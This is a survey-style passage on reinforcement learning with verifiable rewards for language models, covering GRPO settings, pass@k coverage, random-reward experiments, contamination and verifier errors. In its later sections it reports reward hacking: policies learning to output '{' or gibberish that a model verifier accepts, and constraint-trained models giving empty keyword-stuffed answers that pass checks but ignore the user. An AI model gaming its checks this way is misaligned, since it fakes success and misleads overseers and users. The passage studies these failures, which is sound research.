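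The division by length is older than GRPO. Liu and colleagues found it in the PPO code of TRL, OpenRLHF, veRL, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero, even though PPO's formula doesn't include it. They suspect that developers carried it over from pretraining, where every block of text has the same length and the division changes nothing. It could do little damage in early RLHF, where one summary might have 25 tokens and another 50, but it matters far more when one answer has 500 tokens and another 15,000.

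Liu and colleagues also objected to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because it gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the policy. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes these questions as getting larger advantages than those the policy solves half the time. That is true only of the rare answers, such as a single correct one out of eight. The absolute values of the eight advantages in that group add up to 5.3, compared with 8 for an evenly split group. Without the division, the totals are 1.75 and 4. Dividing therefore raises the hard question's total from 44 to 66 percent of the evenly split question's. Whether that is a flaw is debatable, since TRICE had sought a similar effect.

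### Which settings survived

| Setting | RLHF replications and Tülu 3 | Reasoning projects of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | β around 0.05 | 0.001 in R1-Zero, none in Open-Reasoner-Zero, DAPO and Dr. GRPO |
| Clipping limit | 0.2 in both directions | 0.2 down and 0.28 up in DAPO, 10 in R1 |
| Unfinished answers | Fixed penalty of −1 or −10 | Left out of the loss, with a gradual penalty near the limit, in DAPO |
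| Averaging over tokens | Within each answer in TRL and OpenRLHF | By a constant in Dr. GRPO, across the group in DAPO |
| Rescaling of advantages | Across the batch | Within each group in GRPO, none in Dr. GRPO |

DeepSeek-R1 still used clipping, but with a limit of 10 instead of 0.2. This lets a ratio rise to 11 before clipping takes effect, and because ratios are never negative, there is effectively no lower limit. DeepSeek reports that a smaller value cut off the training signal for many tokens, while a larger one could make training unstable. In Ivison and colleagues' PPO, clipping had no effect because a single update per batch kept every ratio at 1. DeepSeek and DAPO both sampled 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 updates, so the policy changed between updates and the ratios could move away from 1.

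The KL penalty changed the most, and the reasons for dropping it are only partly convincing. The DAPO team argues that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway. Liu and colleagues point out that a rule, unlike a reward model, stays accurate however far the policy moves. Both are good reasons to expect higher math scores without the penalty. But in Tülu 3 the penalty had also protected skills that the reward didn't measure. The DAPO and Dr. GRPO experiments tested only math, so they couldn't have detected losses in other skills.

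DeepSeek found another problem with how PPO applies the penalty. PPO subtracts it from the reward at every token, so the total penalty grows with the length of the answer. With a β of 0.05 and a log-ratio that averages 0.01 per token, a 50-token summary loses 0.025 points, but a 10,000-token solution loses 5, more than a reward of 1 for a correct answer could offset. GRPO's separate penalty avoids this. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so the penalty limited how quickly the model changed but not how far it could move over the whole run.

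Some developers returned to older training choices. In *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, Lambert notes that developers are reviving the KL penalty to stabilize long training runs for agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. He also names two reasoning models, Mistral's Magistral and Xiaomi's MiMo, whose training rescales advantages across the whole batch, as the earlier PPO programs did.

### Shared code, people and citations

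The connection to RLHF is easiest to document in the code. TinyZero and DAPO ran on veRL, and Mini-R1 on TRL. Liu and colleagues used Oat, a package several of them had written for "online alignment", which trains a model on feedback about its latest answers. DeepSeek wrote its own training framework but generated answers with vLLM, as OpenRLHF and Tülu 3 had done. Five separate programs also contain the length division, which is consistent with developers borrowing code from one another, although they could have made the same mistake independently.

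Open-Reasoner-Zero also reused some earlier training data. According to Liu and colleagues, its question set combines AIME problems, the NuminaMath collection and the MATH prompts from Tülu 3.

Several people moved from one kind of project to the other. *HybridFlow* has nine authors, and five of them, including Guangming Sheng, are on DAPO's infrastructure team. Xibin Wu is an author on both the OpenRLHF and HybridFlow papers. Shengyi Huang and Lewis Tunstall, who had worked on TRL, helped create NuminaMath. R1's team, by contrast, came largely from DeepSeek's own math project. Practical knowledge could have spread through these shared contributors, but the overlap doesn't show which ideas they brought with them.

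Liu and colleagues cite Tülu 3 when they explain that reasoning models use rule-based verifiers. They also note that Dr. GRPO, which removes a term from GRPO, has the same advantage as RLOO apart from a constant factor. For RLOO they cite Ahmadian and colleagues, who had recommended it for RLHF a year earlier.

DAPO cites InstructGPT, DeepSeek's work, the RLHF software paper *HybridFlow*, and two earlier projects that trained on correctness, VinePPO and RLEF. It does not cite Tülu 3, though the team may still have known about it.

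## 2025 to 2026: how much the checked reward itself teaches

DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the open models that followed it scored much higher after reinforcement learning on checked answers, but researchers disagreed about why. Some thought RLVR taught models to solve problems they could not solve before. Others thought the pretrained models could already solve these problems sometimes, and that training only made the correct answers more frequent.

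The difference is partly a matter of degree. A model that finds a solution once in a million attempts can't solve the problem in any useful sense, although RLVR could in theory make even that solution nearly certain. Anyone who claims that a model "could already" solve a problem therefore has to specify the number of attempts.

### How average accuracy can rise while coverage falls

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass@1 is ordinary average accuracy. At large k, pass@k is the share of problems the model can solve when given many attempts.

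The table uses invented numbers for a test with only two problems.

| | Base model | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt, problem A | 30% | 90% |
| Success per attempt, problem B | 4% | 0.2% |
| Pass@1 | 17.0% | 45.1% |
| Pass@8 | 61.0% | 50.8% |
| Pass@64 | 96.3% | 56.0% |

The trained model is far better with one attempt per problem. But with 64 attempts, the base model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model still has an 88 percent chance of never solving problem B.

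GRPO can produce this pattern because it learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong. With eight answers per group, the base model gets every answer to problem B wrong in 72 percent of groups. Problem A provides a training signal much more often, and its updates change the same weights that the model uses for B. If those updates favor an approach that works for A over the one that B needs, the model becomes less likely to solve B.

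### Base models with hundreds of attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for this pattern in models that other groups had already trained. For math they used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The trained versions came from SimpleRL-Zoo, DAPO and the Dr. GRPO project. They also tested models trained on programming and on geometry problems with pictures.

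The trained models did better in every area with few attempts per question, but the base models overtook them, usually between tens and hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and math questions, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts. The DAPO and Dr. GRPO models also lost initial leads of up to almost 30 points. When Yue and colleagues trained a 7B model themselves, the share of training questions it solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share it solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell steadily. The DeepSeekMath team had noticed a similar pattern in a smaller test a year earlier.

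A model given hundreds of attempts at a math problem may get the right answer by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems the models had solved, those with less than 5 percent accuracy. The base model had at least one soundly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Lucky guesses are less of a concern in programming because a guessed program rarely passes a full set of tests.

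The choice of algorithm made little difference. Yue and colleagues compared six, including PPO, GRPO, RLOO and DAPO, by subtracting each trained model's pass@1 from the base model's pass@256. On held-out problems of the same kind, all six gaps were between 42.6 and 43.9 points. A small KL penalty, which is meant to keep the policy close to the base model, left pass@1 about the same but surprisingly lowered pass@128 considerably. Sampling the trained model more randomly, to match the base model's variety, recovered only part of the lost coverage.

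Yue and colleagues conclude that the reasoning of current RLVR models already exists in their base models. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on coverage. The base model assigned quite high probability to the trained model's solutions, but those solutions came from only two AIME problems. On AIME 2024 as a whole, the base model solved all but a few of the problems that the trained model solved.

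Distillation, finetuning on a stronger model's answers, did extend coverage. Qwen2.5-Math-7B finetuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat the base model at every k, which shows that a 7B model can learn new ways of solving problems. R1's own skills came largely from reinforcement learning on a much larger model than any Yue and colleagues tested.

### Longer training and easier problems first

Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would take a model beyond what its base model can do. *ProRL*, a May 2025 paper from Nvidia, argued that it could if the training ran long enough. The argument is reasonable, since many of the open runs were short. The programming model in Yue and colleagues' study, for example, had trained for 832 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero.

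More training steps don't help much if the model never answers the hard problems correctly. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies this as the main obstacle, because problems at the edge of a model's ability give it nothing to reinforce. A curriculum, which orders problems so that each prepares the model for harder ones, could overcome this. Suppose a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts. With 16 answers per group, only 1.6 percent of groups contain a correct one. If practice on related, easier problems raises the success rate to 5 percent, 56 percent of groups contain a correct answer, and ordinary RLVR can then improve the model further.

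*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* also gives a test that either side can use. The boundary has moved if the trained model solves problems that the base model couldn't solve in the same large number of attempts. Higher pass@1 alone doesn't meet this standard. On a 30-problem contest, even a real shift might mean only one or two more problems solved.

### Random and wrong rewards

If RLVR mostly brings out what a model can already do, it might not need an accurate reward. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how inaccurate the reward could be and still improve the model. (Rulin Shao, the lead author, is not the Shao who introduced GRPO.) The team, which included Lambert and Hannaneh Hajishirzi from Tülu 3, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO several times on the same questions, changing only the rule that decided which answers earned a reward of 1.

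| Reward | What earned a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | A correct answer | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | The most common of 64 answers from the untrained model | +27.1 |
| Wrong label | A particular incorrect answer | +24.1 |
| Random | Any answer, with a chance of one half | +21.4 |
| Format | Any answer with something in a box | +13.8 |

Random rewards raised the model's score from 49.4 percent to about 71 percent. For the wrong-label reward, Shao and colleagues chose questions where the majority vote was wrong and rewarded that answer. They suggest that this helped because many wrong answers were close to correct ones and came from mostly sound reasoning.

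Other models responded differently. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except the random one. OLMo 2 7B stayed about level or got worse with the uninformative rewards and improved substantially only with the answer key. Llama models also rarely gained from random or wrong rewards, and some lost accuracy. An experiment on Qwen2.5-Math alone would therefore be misleading about how much RLVR depends on its reward.

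### Why a coin toss can change a model

Random rewards shouldn't push a model in any direction on average. GRPO's advantages add up to zero within each group, so random rewards discourage correct answers as often as they reinforce them. This holds even though most of Qwen's answers are already correct, because most of the penalized answers are correct too.

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, which the DAPO team had already found to hold back rare tokens more than likely ones. A token with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching the usual upper limit, but once it falls below 0.72, clipping cancels any further push downward. Clipping therefore cancels some downward pushes on likely tokens but no upward ones, and over many updates this makes the policy do more of what it already tended to do.

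To test the role of clipping, Shao and colleagues removed it in three ways, for example by making only one update per batch. None of these runs improved reliably. Some rose and some fell by chance, depending on the random seed. In June 2025 they still left the exact mechanism to future work, but by the February 2026 revision they gave clipping bias as the explanation.

Qwen2.5-Math happened to benefit from doing more of what it usually did. Before training, 65 percent of its answers to MATH-500 included Python code, although it could not run the code and instead wrote out a predicted output. Answers with code were correct 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for answers in words alone. (A table in the paper gives 35.0 percent for the latter, but only 28.0 fits the overall accuracy of 49.4 percent.) Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6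 percent. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this increase would have added about 10 of the 21.4 points gained.

A prompt could produce much of the same gain without training. When Shao and colleagues made Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin every answer with a statement that it would use Python, its accuracy rose to 64.4 percent. The same opening cut the accuracy of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B from 41.6 to 22.2 percent. OLMo 2 7B never wrote code before training, and a finetuned version wrote code in 98 percent of answers but was less accurate when it did. Those models had no comparably useful behavior for random rewards to reinforce.

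When trained with the answer key, by contrast, Qwen2.5-Math first used code more and then less as it got better at solving problems in words. The correct reward therefore taught the model something that random rewards didn't, even though the two led to final MATH-500 scores less than 8 points apart.

### Had Qwen seen the test?

The gap between correct and random rewards was much clearer on newer problems. On AIME 2024, Shao and colleagues measured a gain of 15.3 points with rewards based on the answer key and 10.2 with random rewards. On AIME 2025, whose questions were newer than the models' training data, the answer key had a clear advantage over the other rewards, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

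In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that test problems had contaminated Qwen's pretraining data. They gave models the first 60 percent of each problem and checked whether they could write the rest word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: exact completions (%) | Llama 3.1 8B: exact completions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0.0 |
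| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6 percent of the truncated MATH-500 problems, though the truncated text often left out part of the question. On LiveMathBench, it scored 2.0 percent. This gap is very hard to explain unless the model had already seen many of the older MATH-500 problems.

Contamination may also explain the gains from random rewards, but this is less certain. Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems of chosen lengths from random numbers and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards improved the model steadily. Random rewards made training unstable without a reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly damaged the model. They conclude that strong math ability can't be the reason random rewards worked on MATH-500. But long decimal calculations differ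 from competition problems in more than novelty, and a habit that helps with one might not help with the other. New competition problems would make a closer comparison.

They also found that some of the apparent improvement came from a poor starting score. Qwen's official chat template, the set of markers around a question and its answer, substantially lowered the base models' accuracy. Much of the gain during training only restored the accuracy Qwen2.5-Math-7B had without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related criticism in a review of several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*. They argue that if a paper claims training improved a model's reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model when the original has a few worked examples in its prompt, since these require no training.

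Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject both clipping and contamination as the main cause of the gains from random rewards. They argue that the clipping effect is too small and that random rewards harm a more accurate model less because it writes fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. They also report gains on models other than Qwen. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes instead that training with a meaningless reward switches Qwen2.5 from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. The retrieval and clipping explanations can overlap, since clipping could strengthen a habit of retrieving answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of unreliable verifiers, calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

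### Results that depend on the random seed

Small benchmarks made these disputes harder to settle. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used for sampling answers. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, and by up to 13 points on AMC 2023, which has 40. An apparent 5-point gain on AIME may therefore be due to chance.

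Averaging several answers per problem reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Olmo 3 7B Think, a reasoning model from Ai2, answered each AIME 2024 problem eight times with each of three seeds. Its average accuracy was 71.7, 67.9 and 70.8 percent. On AIME 2025, its pass@8 was 80.0, 86.7 and 76.7 percent, a range of three problems. A claim that RLVR moved the boundary by two problems on such a test needs repeated runs.

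Noise can't explain the main result of *Spurious Rewards*, because a gain of 21.4 points on MATH-500 means 107 more problems solved. Noise does matter for the small AIME 2025 gains and for any comparison of two methods whose scores differ by a few points.

### What open training data can rule out

Alibaba hasn't published Qwen's pretraining data, so Wu and colleagues had to infer from the model's behavior what it had seen. With OLMo 2, anyone can search the data for a test question, or repeat an experiment on checkpoints from before and after the model saw a particular kind of material. This makes OLMo models useful as controls in a dispute about what a model had already learned before reinforcement learning.

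Openly released training data can still overlap with benchmarks. OLMo 2's data included GSM8K's training problems. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) searched the post-training data of its successor, Olmo 3, for runs of 13 words or symbols that also appeared in any of 15 tests. Overlap was at most 2 percent for nine of the tests but between 7 and 30 percent for the other six, including IFEval, HumanEval and two parts of MATH. The search could miss reworded problems and didn't cover the pretraining data.

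OLMo 2 and Qwen also differ in much more than contamination. In Shao and colleagues' setup, OLMo 2 7B solved only 9 percent of MATH-500 before training and had no useful habit of writing code. Its failure to gain from random rewards fits the other explanations as well as it fits contamination. A cleaner experiment would give random rewards to two OLMo checkpoints that are identical except that one had MATH-500 added to its training data.

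### Random rewards on OLMo checkpoints

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used OLMo 2's public checkpoints to ask when in training a model begins to respond to rewards. They trained many checkpoints of the 7B model for 500 steps each, with either correct or random rewards, and tested them on newly generated arithmetic word problems.

After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards raised accuracy by more than half a point on average. By the end of pretraining, at 3.9 trillion tokens, correct rewards raised accuracy from 2.5 percent to an average of 82 percent, while random rewards added 4.3 points, so most of the gain depended on the rewards being correct. Only 5 billion tokens into mid-training, the next stage, in which OLMo 2 saw most of its math problems, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, from a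 starting point of 13.5 percent.

The eight runs behind that average varied widely. Four ended between 59.0 and 77.5 percent, and the rest did much worse. Across the twelve mid-training checkpoints that Mao and colleagues tested, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. Their summary figures often show the best run at each checkpoint, which makes the effect look more dependable than it is. Someone without an answer key could not tell which run to keep.

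Still, the result weakens two explanations. Leaked test questions can't account for gains on newly generated problems, although mid-training had included many problems of the same style. The model's current accuracy, which Chen and colleagues emphasize, isn't a sufficient explanation either. Mao and colleagues trained the last pretraining checkpoint and the first mid-training checkpoint on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. With answers written by the mid-training checkpoint, the earlier model gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7. With answers written by the earlier model, the gains were 0.6 and 4.5. In each comparison, both models were trained on the same number of rewarded wrong answers, so something else about the later model made it respond more.

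Mao and colleagues also replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompt still asked for a math solution in a certain format, training with random rewards raised one mid-training checkpoint's accuracy from 20.5 percent to as much as 68.5 percent. Without that instruction, accuracy never rose above 23 percent. The model can't have learned arithmetic from meaningless questions, so training must have brought out an ability it already had. It may have learned only to use its existing skill in the requested format, and the researchers acknowledge that the mechanism could be that superficial.

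The gain from correct rewards at the end of pretraining doesn't settle the pass@k dispute. If that checkpoint had solved each problem in 2.5 percent of its attempts, its pass@64 before training would have been 80 percent, close to the 82 percent it reached after training. Mao and colleagues suggest measuring pass@k as a next step. Wu and colleagues report that correct rewards took Qwen beyond its original limit on their generated arithmetic problems, but in their MATH-500 charts they set that limit at 16 attempts, far fewer than the hundreds Yue and colleagues used.

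### Which stage makes answers alike

A fall in pass@k at large k suggests that a model's answers have become less varied. RLVR may not be the main cause, because most released models also go through SFT and DPO. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety in 13 checkpoints of the 7B Olmo 3 model, covering the base model and the end of each stage in three post-training recipes. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, from arithmetic to stories, and used a separate network to measure how much the answers differed in meaning.

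Think writes out long reasoning before it answers, and Instruct answers directly. The RL-Zero models go straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

| Recipe | Change in SFT | Change in DPO | Change in RL | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

All numbers are percentages of the base model's variety, averaged over the tasks. SFT reduced variety the most, especially in Think, whose SFT examples came from only two other reasoning models. Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint and regained some variety by training on answers from more sources. Some tasks differed from the average. On GSM8K, for example, Instruct's RL stage removed variety equal to 37 percent of the base model's.

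In the RL-Zero row, reinforcement learning appears to reduce the variety of a model's answers very little. But training that barely changes the answers will preserve their variety, and these models improved little on some tasks. They solved between 49 and 61 percent of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56 percent for the base model and 93 percent for Think.

Some of the variety was lost because training removed wrong answers, which differ from one another, and that part of the loss is desirable. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers only. On IFEval, 83 percent of the decline remained, so the correct answers had also become more alike. On the programming test HumanEval, less than 10 percent remained.

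The study removed the reasoning and measured only the final answers, so it can't show whether models lost ways of reaching a solution. It also sampled too few answers to detect the rare successes that Yue and colleagues counted. A solution that appears in 4 percent of answers hardly affects average variety, but it can determine whether the model solves the problem in 64 attempts. HumanEval does show the same reversal on a small scale. Think solved 87.7 percent of the tasks on the first attempt and Instruct solved 81.2 percent, but with 16 attempts Instruct led 98.2 percent to 95.7.

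## From mid-2025: wider checks, faulty checks and rubrics

Most requests to a chatbot don't come with an answer key, as math problems do. From mid-2025, several groups tried to extend RLVR to such requests. Some wrote checking functions for more kinds of constraint, and others had a language model do the checking. Both approaches had problems familiar from learned reward models.

### Training on several constraints at once

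Tülu 3 followed IFEval's constraints far more reliably than the unfamiliar ones in IFEval-OOD. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) tried to close this gap with a new test and new training data. Their team included Lambert, Ivison, Hajishirzi and Shengyi Huang, who had all worked on Tülu 3.

The test, IFBench, has 300 prompts and 58 types of constraint that IFEval doesn't contain. Some constraints came from chatbot users and the team wrote others, keeping only those that a Python function can check. One requires two statements for every question in the response. The team added the constraints to requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. These requests had never been released, so models were unlikely to have trained on them. Annotators checked that each constraint fitted its request. When IFBench appeared in July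 2025, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50 percent.

For training, Pyatkin and colleagues wrote another 29 constraints and combined them with IFEval's 25. They attached up to six to each request from Tülu 3's SFT data, avoiding constraints that contradict each other. The reward is a sum over the constraints, so with equal weights an answer that meets three of five earns three fifths of the maximum. This probably suits GRPO, because the answers in a group are less likely to all earn the same reward with five constraints than with one.

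Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training with up to three, although IFEval prompts have at most three and IFBench prompts at most two. Varying the numbers in the constraints also helped. A model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than one trained on the tested range. Training on a wider range that included the tested one worked about as well as training on the tested range alone, and often better.

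| Model (8B) | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 |
| Tülu 3, released version | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 | 87.6 |
| DPO checkpoint after the new constraint training | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 |
| The same with a reward model added | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 | not reported |

(The paper's introduction gives 45.9 for the third IFBench score, but its tables give 44.6.)

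The IFBench score rose by 19.1 points, compared with 3.4 in Tülu 3's own RLVR stage, so practice on a wider range of constraints carries over to new ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored even higher, at 54.1, when training started from the pretrained model. But that run also used a template that prompted the model to reason first and allowed 10,240 tokens instead of 2,048, so the extra reasoning may matter more than the starting point.

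The same checking functions can also select pairs for DPO. With the same prompts and Tülu 3's DPO checkpoint as the starting point, GRPO scored 89.7 on IFEval and DPO scored 79.7. On IFBench the scores were 30.6 and 29.3, a difference of about four prompts. Reinforcement learning was clearly better for familiar constraints, but this comparison gives little evidence about unfamiliar ones.

### When the answer passes and the user loses

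The new training lowered the score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat quality, by 12.2 points. This is a large drop, though Pyatkin and colleagues describe the harm to other benchmarks as slight. They also had GPT-4.1 rate how well answers served the original request, with the constraints removed, and it rated the DPO checkpoint's answers higher than those of the model trained on constraints.

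One prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit. It also required at least 972 words, several keywords and at least six highlighted sections. The trained model kept repeating the keywords in bold and never mentioned flowers or prices. Empty answers had already appeared in Tülu 3's early constraint experiments.

Some constraints conflict with the task even when the model tries to do both. For example, a one-sentence summary in which each word starts with the next letter of the alphabet will probably be bad. Pyatkin and colleagues removed such conflicts from IFBench by hand, but a training set of 60,000 to 100,000 automatically combined prompts is too large to filter this way.

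To fix this, they brought back Tülu 3's reward model. If an answer earned any reward from the verifier, the reward model scored it too. A score above 7, roughly the reward model's average, added 1 to the reward, and a lower score subtracted 0.5. For a single constraint worth 1 point, a good answer that met it got 2, an empty answer that met it got 0.5, and an answer that violated it got 0.

An empty answer can therefore still earn more than the average reward. If two of eight answers are empty but meet the constraint and the other six violate it, the average reward is 0.125, and GRPO makes the empty answers more likely. It makes them less likely only if at least two of the other six meet the constraint and satisfy the reward model.

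This version recovered 10.3 of the 12.2 points lost on AlpacaEval 2 but kept only 4.5 of the 19.1 gained on IFBench. Longer training might have improved the tradeoff, since the run lasted 1,100 steps and the team's runs typically took about 2,000. Some of the recovery may have occurred because the reward model and AlpacaEval 2's judge score responses similarly, since the reward model was trained on GPT-4o's grades and the judge is GPT-4.

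Some requirements, such as a friendly tone, are difficult to check with a program. *VerIF* (2025) used QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, as a verifier to train Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint to follow instructions. But a language model makes different mistakes from a program, and a policy can learn to exploit them.

### Two kinds of verifier error

A verifier can reject a right answer (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive). Suppose the policy answers correctly with probability p, and the verifier rejects a share n of right answers and accepts a share a of wrong ones. The expected reward is

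p(1 − n) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − n)p

Rejecting right answers lowers the expected reward, while accepting wrong ones raises it. Both errors reduce the factor 1 − a − n, which determines how much the expected reward rises as accuracy improves.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, studied verifiers that reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. According to the survey *Checking the Checkers*, their rule-based verifier rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones. A language model verifier rejected 16.2 percent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 percent of wrong ones.

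| Expected reward | Perfect verifier | Rule-based | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a right answer | 1 | 0.896 | 0.838 |
| For a wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 0.336 |
| On average, at 50% accuracy | 0.500 | 0.448 | 0.587 |
| On average, at 60% accuracy | 0.600 | 0.538 | 0.637 |

With the language model, a 10-point gain in accuracy raises the average reward by only 0.05, half as much as it should, but right answers still earn more on average than wrong ones. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which cancels the constant a. As long as a + n is below 1, random errors therefore weaken the training signal without reversing it.

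In one experiment in *Checking the Checkers*, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40 percent of the training questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 percent when no rewards were reversed. When they reversed half the rewards, so that a + n was 1, the model learned nothing, as the formula predicts. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with 30 percent reversed, so the formula leaves out something important about the model.

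The formula also assumes that errors occur at random. Suppose the language model verifier always accepts an answer that consists only of "{". A policy with 60 percent accuracy gets an average reward of 0.637 when it tries to solve the problems, but a reward of 1 every time it writes "{". A test of the verifier before training could miss this flaw if the untrained policy never writes such an answer.

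### What reinforcement learning found in the verifiers

Yuzhen Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured both errors and then trained models against the same verifiers. They collected 8,000 answers to questions from four math datasets and had GPT-4o decide which were correct. Its decisions closely matched human annotators' on a sample of 1,000.

More than 99 percent of the answers that three common rule-based verifiers accepted, including the one in veRL, were correct. But the verifiers rejected 14 percent of correct answers on average, and 22 percent on the hardest dataset. A rule may fail to match equivalent answers, such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes", or 0.5π and 90°. The rules rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solved harder problems with more complicated answers.

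Huang and colleagues had a small language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, recheck every answer that Hugging Face's rules rejected. They applied GRPO to the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B model and compared the best checkpoints on six math benchmarks. The second check raised the average score from 55.0 to 57.3 percent and lengthened training by about a quarter. Cai and colleagues used a similar second check to estimate how often their rules were wrong and adjust the training for those errors.

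Huang and colleagues then finetuned the small model to be a better verifier. Among answers that the rules had rejected, it recognized 62 percent of the correct ones, up from 49 percent, and 73 percent of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68 percent. But training with it gave a best average score of only 55.6 percent, lower than with the original model. After about 450 iterations, the training reward rose sharply, while the reward that GPT-4o would have given later fell steeply. The policy had learned to write a single symbol such as "{" or long gibberish, which the verifier accepted.

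Ivison and colleagues had seen a milder version of this mismatch with reward models in RLHF. A test on a fixed set of answers can't show how a verifier will judge new answers that the policy generates during training.

To look for such weaknesses, Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds of fake answer on a range of verifiers. Empty symbols fooled the finetuned verifier 29.5 percent of the time and the original model 23.6 percent of the time. So the original model was also vulnerable, and the policy may not have found its weakness. The xVerify models, which give a verdict without writing reasoning before it, were the most robust. In a training run with one of them, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's.

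GPT-4o is an imperfect judge for this test too. *Checking the Checkers* reports another study in which single symbols and stock opening phrases fooled it 14.6 percent of the time on average. Any exploit that worked on both models would have been hard to detect in the comparison.

Programs can also accept wrong answers if they check too little, as when tests for code cover only a few inputs. A policy can exploit any such weakness it reaches often enough. In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, also described in *Checking the Checkers*, a rule that accepted any answer containing the word "python" reduced a model's accuracy on arithmetic tasks from 85.6 to 0.6 percent.

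### DR Tulu's rubrics

No answer key can cover everything that makes a research report good. A rubric lists separate criteria for a particular question, and a language model judges how well an answer meets each one. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train an 8B model for deep research, which means repeatedly searching the web and scientific papers, then writing a long answer with citations. Rulin Shao had also led the work on random rewards. Her team at Ai2, the University of Washington and other universities again included Ivison and Hajishirzi.

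The judge gives an answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion. The rubric score is

(sum of weight × judge's score) / (sum of the positive weights)

Suppose a user asks how well a vaccine protects older people, and the rubric gives a weight of 3 to reporting the main trial's result, 2 to explaining how protection changes over time, and −1 to copying long passages from sources. An answer that fully meets the first criterion, half meets the second and copies long passages scores (3 + 1 − 1)/5 = 0.6.

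Shao and colleagues let the rubrics change during training:

1. Before training, search the web for each question and have GPT-4.1 write criteria based on the results. These criteria stay in use throughout.
2. At each training step, sample several answers from the policy. Show GPT-4.1 the answers, the searches behind them and the existing criteria, and ask for new criteria that separate the better answers from the worse ones.
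3. Have GPT-4.1-mini score every answer on every criterion, and update the policy with GRPO.
4. Among the criteria added during training, drop any on which all the answers score the same. Keep only a limited number of the rest, choosing those with the most varied scores.

(About 4,000 of the roughly 9,000 questions came with rubrics, which replaced the first step.)

The searches give GPT-4.1 facts it may not know and make its criteria more specific. With search results, more than half of the criteria named a specific fact that the answer should contain, compared with 22 percent without them. Comparing answers also helps GPT-4.1 find flaws that nobody predicted. In a small experiment, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on a single request for a survey paper, and some of its answers contained pointless Python code. The new criteria penalized the code, which then became less common.

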